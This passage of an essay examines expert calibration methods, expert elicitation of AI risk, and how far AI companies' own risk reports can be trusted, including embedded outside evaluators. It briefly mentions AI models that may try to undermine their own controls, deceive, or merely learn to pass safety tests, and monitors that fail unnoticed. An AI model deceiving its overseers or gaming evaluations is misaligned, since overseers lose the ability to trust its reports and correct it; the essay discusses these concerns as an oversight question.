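In this experiment, discussion improved the single estimates more than averaging did. Moløkken-Østvold (2004), in *Effort and Schedule Estimation of Software Development Projects*, reports that four of the five teams agreed on a higher figure than their members' average. Their estimates were still about a third too low on average. After the discussion, each member privately gave a new estimate, and these averaged 1,424 hours, up from 1,088, so the members had apparently changed their minds rather than just given in to the group.

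The teams seem to have gained mainly by finding forgotten work. Five participants said they had left out activities, and some teams identified tasks that none of their members had listed alone. A team of four programmers, or one whose members hadn't made their own estimates first, might have gained less.

Psychologists have often found that discussion makes a group's decision more extreme, so a team of optimists could become more optimistic. That didn't happen here, but these teams had no contract to win and no manager pressing for a low figure. Where such pressure exists, the Delphi method may be safer. Experts estimate anonymously, a moderator shows them the group's answers, and they revise over several rounds. Software companies seem to use this method rarely. Moløkken-Østvold mentions a study of 145 projects at an outsourcing company, only three of which used it.

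### Giving more weight to better-calibrated experts

A simple average weights everyone equally, including people whose ranges are nearly always wrong. Cooke's method, named after the mathematician Roger Cooke, weights experts by their results on test questions whose answers the researchers know but the experts don't. Each expert's weight is their calibration score multiplied by a score for how precise their answers are. Anyone whose calibration score falls below a cut-off gets no weight.

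Jørgensen's figures for the maintenance experiment include one professional whose 90% ranges contained the actual effort in only 3 of 30 tasks. If those tasks had been test questions, the method would have given no weight to this person's ranges for the next project.

Most comparisons have favoured Cooke's weights over equal weights. Critics object that many of these comparisons scored the experts on the same questions used to set their weights, which favours Cooke's method. The advantage is smaller in fairer comparisons, which score the experts on questions that were not used to set the weights.

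Experts can also do well on short tests by luck. Suppose an expert's 90% ranges contain the true value only 70% of the time. This expert still has about a 15% chance of getting nine or ten out of ten test questions right. In a panel of five such experts, at least one is more likely than not to look well calibrated and receive most of the weight.

The test questions also have to resemble the real ones. Experts who are well calibrated about next month's software failures may not be well calibrated about disasters that have never happened, and nobody can write test questions with known answers about those.

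### Expert estimates of AI risks

Several projects in 2025 and 2026 used structured procedures to quantify risks from AI. *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (2025) asked cybersecurity experts how likely a criminal group would be to develop and deploy malware successfully with help from a hypothetical AI model. The experts saw the hardest task the model could solve in Cybench, the set of hacking problems mentioned earlier. By repeating the question with harder tasks, the researchers could convert test scores into probabilities of real harm.

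The procedure, called IDEA (investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate), is a version of the Delphi method. Experts make their own estimates, discuss why they disagree, and then revise their estimates privately. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) doesn't require them to agree, and uses the median to limit the influence of outliers. The median is reasonable for everyday quantities, but may be risky for rare disasters. If four experts put a risk at 1% or 2% and a fifth says 30%, the median is at most 2%, even if the fifth is the only one who has noticed a serious hazard.

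IDEA also asks for estimates in a particular format. In *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025), experts gave a lowest plausible value, a highest plausible value, a best guess and their confidence that the truth lay between the limits. Earlier work on the protocol suggests that this format reduces overconfidence. Unlike the fixed-range question, however, it lets experts choose the range. The seven consultancy teams described earlier also set their own ranges before stating their confidence, and they were still badly overconfident. That study was small and came from another field, so it can't show that IDEA fails, but it is a reason to test the procedure on cyber risks rather than assume that it works.

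Such testing would add to an already heavy workload. For one model of ransomware attacks, each expert had to provide 50 best guesses, with ranges and reasons, and the whole process took weeks or months. The researchers checked whether the experts' answers were coherent, but they distinguish this from calibration against real outcomes. An expert's estimates can be coherent even if they are all too low, for example by a factor of ten.

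*Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (2025) includes a "recalibration" step, based on Delphi, that is meant to reduce extreme differences between assessors. This brings their estimates closer together but doesn't necessarily improve their calibration.

The largest of these exercises, *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), was a Delphi study of 272 experts. They estimated the chance that each of 24 types of AI risk would cause catastrophic harm within five years, such as more than a million deaths or over $100 billion in losses. For 18 of the 24, they put the chance at 10% or more if current trends continue.

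These forecasts are specific enough for a rough check later. If the probabilities are right, the expected number of risk types that cause a catastrophe within five years is at least 1.8 (18 × 10%), whether or not the risks are related. But if no catastrophe happens, that may be only weak evidence about the experts' calibration. The chance of no catastrophe would be 15% with 18 independent risks of exactly 10% each, and 90% if those risks always occurred together.

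*Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026), a workshop report, describes calibration against real outcomes as a key unresolved challenge. Different groups of experts also disagree, so it isn't clear whose answers to use even as a provisional standard. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) points out further weaknesses of surveys, including the effects of wording and of who agrees to take part.

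Some researchers are trying to replace the human experts with language models, which can answer hundreds of such questions quickly. *Scalable Delphi* (2026) proposes a way to evaluate these simulated panels. A model's record of forecasting news events would be some evidence of its calibration, but according to the workshop report, benchmarks comparing human and AI forecasters have not yet covered the technical questions that matter most for AI risk. A simulated panel judged by its agreement with human experts could score well by repeating their mistakes.

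## How much weight should an AI company's own risk assessment carry?

An AI company's risk report deserves a lot of weight when it gives results that other people can check, such as test scores, and very little when it gives a small probability of catastrophe. The evidence about engineers is a good reason to suspect that such probabilities are too low, but it can't show by how much.

### Does the record of engineers carry over?

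The people who write a risk report work for a company that gains from a low rating, since a high one could delay a product or require expensive precautions. They get almost no feedback on rare disasters, and their profession has a record of giving ranges for its estimates that are far too narrow.

Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg add in *Probing the Improbable* (2008) that people who hope for a particular answer are more likely to build a model that produces it. They expect this bias in critics who want to show danger as well as in advocates who want to show safety.

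*Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023), a paper on public risk assessment, compares AI with the loss of the Space Shuttle Challenger. One objection to the comparison is that the Shuttle's engineers had objective probabilities, which AI researchers lack. *Big Bang, Low Bar* argues that this is only a difference of degree, because the engineers had no large statistical trials either, and risk managers often have to work with imprecise and contested judgements. That is a fair reply, but it applies equally to reassuring and alarming estimates.

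Published assessments could also be too low because companies that underestimate the risk are more likely to go ahead with a release, just as customers tend to pick bids that are too low. Suppose five companies each consider releasing a similar model with a true risk of 1%. They estimate the risk at 0.3%, 0.6%, 1%, 1.4% and 1.7%, and each will release only if its estimate is below 0.5%. The only company that releases its model has underestimated the risk more than threefold, although the five estimates are right on average.

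Estimating hours of work is a different task from estimating the chance of a disaster, and nobody seems to have tested whether people who are bad at one are bad at the other. We therefore can't use a 60% hit rate for effort ranges (the share that contain the actual effort) to calculate a correction for a risk report. The causes of the errors carry over better, because a developer who forgets a task and a safety analyst who forgets a hazard both end up with an estimate that is too low.

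Developers also have evidence that nobody else has. The evaluator Apollo Research argues in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) that some of the worst risks may arise while a company is using a model internally, long before release, and that many risks depend as much on the company's precautions as on the model. An outsider who sees only the finished product will miss both the internal use and the precautions. Inside knowledge also made the ranges that professionals gave for project effort more informative. But such knowledge helps readers only if the company passes it on accurately, and Anthropic's public account of its research speed in August was more reassuring than its private one.

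A third argument is that the safety staff who assess a model are often not the people who built it. This should help, since professionals who judged someone else's estimates were less overconfident than those who judged their own. But safety staff still work for the company. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says outside evaluators shouldn't hold shares in the company they evaluate or depend on it financially, a standard no employee could meet. A realistic estimate from the safety team also doesn't help the public if managers publish a different one, as happened with the Shuttle.

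Some assessments seem cautious. Anthropic raised its misalignment rating in August, and in November it declared its research-speed threshold met on the basis of expectations alone. METR has also agreed with several of the company's low ratings. These cases count against the view that companies always understate risk, but they are weaker evidence than they look, because describing its models as powerful may help a company attract customers and investors. It would be stronger evidence if a company said that one of its powerful models was too dangerous to use.

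It seems reasonable to presume that a company underestimates the risk of a rare disaster unless there is specific evidence otherwise, but it would be unfair to presume that its test results also understate risk.

### Which claims can anyone check?

A risk report combines claims of very different kinds, and the final rating depends on all of them.

| Type of claim | Example | How to check it | Most relevant evidence |
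|---|---|---|---|
| Measured capability | The model solves 60% of a set of hacking problems | Repeat the test | Outside evaluators' own tests |
| Predicted capability | The next model won't double the speed of research | Wait some months and compare | Scored forecasts, which have more often been too low than too high |
| Reliability of a safeguard | The monitor catches nearly all attempts to misuse the model | Attack it, and search the records for failures it missed | Safeguards that failed unnoticed, such as the filter with an eleven-month gap |
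| Probability of catastrophe | The risk is very low | Examine the argument, since there are no outcomes to count | The Shuttle and Therac-25 estimates |

Even a measured result can mislead. A model that completes a dangerous task is clearly capable of it, but one that fails might have succeeded with a better prompt or more time. In tests of a model's behaviour, good results are hard to interpret. Cotra (2026) points out in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that training may have only taught models to do well on the tests.

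Claims that a safeguard works need a large number of tests to support them. Suppose testers make 1,000 independent attempts to get past a filter and all of them fail. By the rule of three, the filter could still let through about 0.3% of attempts. At that rate, an attacker who tried 1,000 times would have a 95% chance of getting through at least once. Real attackers also learn from their failures, so the true chance could be higher.

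Cotra, who works at METR but writes in a personal capacity, thinks companies' claims about losing control of AI are currently too imprecise to verify or disprove, so she cares less about auditing them than about getting companies and outside investigators to produce more evidence. A company could help by replacing a claim like "our monitoring is reliable," which is almost impossible to test, with a specific one like "our monitor will flag at least 95 of 100 planted attacks," which a test could disprove within a week.

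### When the argument itself may be wrong

No such test exists for the probability of a catastrophe. Ord and colleagues, who were then at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, point out that a calculated risk applies only if the argument behind it is sound. To get the risk that matters, a reader has to include the possibility that it isn't:

risk = (chance the argument is sound × stated risk) + (chance it is unsound × risk if it is unsound)

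Suppose a company puts the risk of a catastrophe at 1 in 10,000. A reader thinks there is a 5% chance that the argument is unsound, and that the risk would be 1 in 50 if so:

0.95 × 0.0001 + 0.05 × 0.02 = 0.000095 + 0.001 ≈ 0.0011

That is about 1 in 900, or eleven times the stated risk. More than 90% of it comes from the possibility that the argument is flawed. If the company did more work and lowered its stated risk to 1 in a million, the reader's figure would fall only to about 1 in 1,000.

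The result depends heavily on both of the reader's guesses:

| Chance the argument is unsound | Overall risk if an unsound argument means 1 in 50 | Overall risk if it means 1 in 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1 in 8,300 | 1 in 9,900 |
| 1% | 1 in 3,300 | 1 in 9,200 |
| 5% | 1 in 900 | 1 in 6,900 |
| 20% | 1 in 250 | 1 in 3,600 |

The correction matters only when the stated risk is very small. If the company had said 1%, the same 5% chance that its assessment is wrong, with a 1 in 50 risk if it is, would raise the figure only to 1.05%. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017), a legal paper, mentions a talk in which a physicist spoke of probabilities below 10^−40, far smaller than the chance of a mistake in any human argument.

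### Where could the 5% come from?

Nobody has measured how often AI companies' risk arguments are unsound, so any estimate has to rely on rough comparisons. Ord and colleagues start with retractions of scientific papers. Journals had retracted about 1 paper in 16,000 in a large medical database, but the rate was between 0.1% and 1% in a statistical model where every journal received as much scrutiny as the best ones. The rate of serious flaws should be higher, because many flawed papers are never retracted. About 11% of statistical results in a sample from *Nature* and the *British Medical Journal* contained errors, though these were mostly rounding and copying mistakes.

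Another approach is to count the steps in the argument. Ord and colleagues examined a safety case for a particle collider at Brookhaven National Laboratory, which put the risk of destroying the Earth in one particular way at less than 2 in a billion per year. The argument took about 30 steps. If each had a 1 in 10,000 chance of an error, the chance of at least one error would be 0.3%, more than a million times the stated risk.

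Anthropic's August argument about misalignment had eight main claims. If all eight were essential and their errors were independent, keeping the argument's chance of failure to 5% would require about 99.4% certainty in each claim, which is hard to reach for claims about how a new kind of system behaves.

METR's reviews suggest a higher figure. METR found the evidence inadequate in at least one of its five reviews of Anthropic's assessments. If there was only one, such a small sample is consistent with a true rate of inadequate evidence from about 0.5% to 72%.

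But an inadequate argument can still have a true conclusion, and METR thought this one did. The same was true of the safety case for Brookhaven's collider, which had run for five years before two researchers noticed a flaw. The Earth's survival was weaker evidence of safety than it seemed, because nobody would have been left to observe a disaster that destroyed the planet. When the researchers corrected for this, they still estimated the risk at below 1 in a trillion per year.

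The two guesses therefore have to be chosen together. A reader who counts every minor flaw should use a high chance of unsoundness and a low risk if unsound, while one who counts only errors as serious as AECL's in the Therac-25 analysis should use a low chance and a high risk. If moderate flaws count, a 5% chance that an informal argument about AI is unsound seems more likely to be too low than too high. The 1 in 50 risk if it is unsound is even harder to justify, because whoever estimates it must first assume that the best available analysis is wrong.

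### Is this argument too powerful?

Ord and colleagues agree that, in general, doubt about an analysis could mean that the risk is lower than stated as well as higher. But when the stated risk is 1 in 10,000, the true risk can be only slightly lower, and it could be much higher.

Another objection is that the argument could forbid almost anything, since nobody can completely rule out that dropping a pencil will destroy the world. *Big Bang, Low Bar* answers that not dropping the pencil seems just as likely to destroy it, so the two possibilities cancel out. With AI, however, there are plausible ways for a disaster to happen, and the paper notes that the probabilities people claim are far from tiny. Not building a system may also carry risks, such as losing a medical treatment it would have found, and a full decision would have to include them.

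The best response to a possible flaw in an argument is a second argument that doesn't share the flaw. Suppose the company has two independent arguments for its 1 in 10,000 estimate, each with a 5% chance of being unsound, and either would be enough to support the estimate. Both fail only 0.25% of the time, and the overall risk falls from 1 in 900 to about 1 in 6,700. The safety analysis for the Large Hadron Collider used this approach, with three arguments: any black holes would quickly decay; those that didn't would probably keep an electric charge, so any danger from them would already have shown up in nature; and even neutral, stable ones would either grow too slowly to be dangerous or would already have destroyed stars that still exist.

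Outside review helps too, but less than a second argument. If a reviewer catches half of all unsound arguments and never rejects a sound one, passing the review cuts the chance that the argument is unsound from 5% to about 2.6%, and the overall risk to about 1 in 1,600. Ord and colleagues also recommend having a team of devil's advocates attack the assessment.

### Who now checks from the inside?

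In October 2026, Anthropic began giving six METR staff members access similar to an employee's. Boero (2026), in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*, reports that the company can't veto their findings. It can still require them to remove certain sensitive details, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic is also working with SecureBio and the consulting company Accenture.

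OpenAI followed in November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which involves METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each works within an agreed scope and can publish independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays. In *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), Apollo describes sending six people for four months to investigate whether models try to undermine their own alignment or the controls on them. Apollo has the right to explain publicly what limited its work. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of how well the company's internal tests detect behaviour such as deception.

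OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised "employee level" access in September. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) says the pilot appears much more restrictive. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, also thinks it falls short of the promise, but calls the partners credible and the investigations valuable.

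The arrangement covering the most companies is also the vaguest. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX have told the White House that they will each "hire an external auditor to monitor model safety" by 31 December 2026, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. They also committed to minimum standards for their internal controls by 31 January 2027, and aim to have an independent board committee review their compliance by the same date. The pledges are voluntary and set no date for the auditors to finish, according to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026). A company could therefore meet the December deadline before its auditor had examined anything.

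An auditor also needs standards to audit against. When Anthropic (2026) announced its work with Accenture, it acknowledged that no standards yet existed for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report it.

### Are the outsiders any better?

Outside evaluators aren't necessarily better calibrated than the companies. METR's team had not expected the acceleration it found at Anthropic, and nobody has a record of accurately forecasting catastrophes. Outsiders are useful mainly for finding gaps in a company's argument, or differences between what it knows and what it publishes. They can do both without being good at estimating the probability of a disaster.

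Outside evaluators' independence is a more serious problem. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that METR is not. METR has acknowledged that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and Gyges argues that an accountant with such ties would have to withdraw from an audit. METR has only about 35 employees, while Anthropic has thousands. Gyges also objects that Anthropic can withdraw METR's access at any time, whereas a bank can't send its regulator away.

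Some of this criticism is hard to answer. METR says it takes no money from AI companies and can't accept donations from employees of the leading ones, but it does use a significant amount of free access to their models. Its policy is to disclose any conflicts of interest it can't remove, which helps but doesn't eliminate them. But Gyges goes too far in concluding that METR isn't a meaningful check at all. METR has publicly criticised Anthropic's reports, which a reviewer there only to reassure the public would have been unlikely to do.

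Accenture helps businesses adopt AI, so it has an interest in those businesses trusting the technology. Accenture and Anthropic each expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years to build evaluation capacity, and Anthropic says there is no settled system for funding such work.

Independence matters less when readers can see the evidence. Cotra argues that evaluators should publish as much of it as possible, partly so that other scientists can judge the evaluators. If METR's reasoning is open to inspection, a bias in the company's favor should be fairly easy to spot. Redactions, such as those in METR's report on the speed of Anthropic's research, remove this protection. METR was allowed to say when Anthropic had redacted something and whether any findings depended on the missing material. Readers therefore know that something is missing, but they have to trust METR about what it contains.

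### Questions to ask about a risk report

- What does "low" mean as a number, and over what period? Without both, nobody can ever show that the rating was wrong.
- What date does the report describe, and does the company now have a stronger model?
- Which claim would change the rating most if it were false, and who has tried to show that it is false?
- Are the arguments independent, or do they all assume, for example, that models behave the same way in tests as in real use?
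- How many times did someone try to defeat each safeguard, and how would the company know if it had already failed?
- What did the company predict last time, and was it right?
- Does the published version sound more certain than the private one?
- Who chose the outside reviewers, what do they receive from the company, and could it block their report or end their access?
- What did the reviewers see that readers can't, and would their conclusion stand without it?
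- What would the company have had to delay or give up if the rating had been higher?
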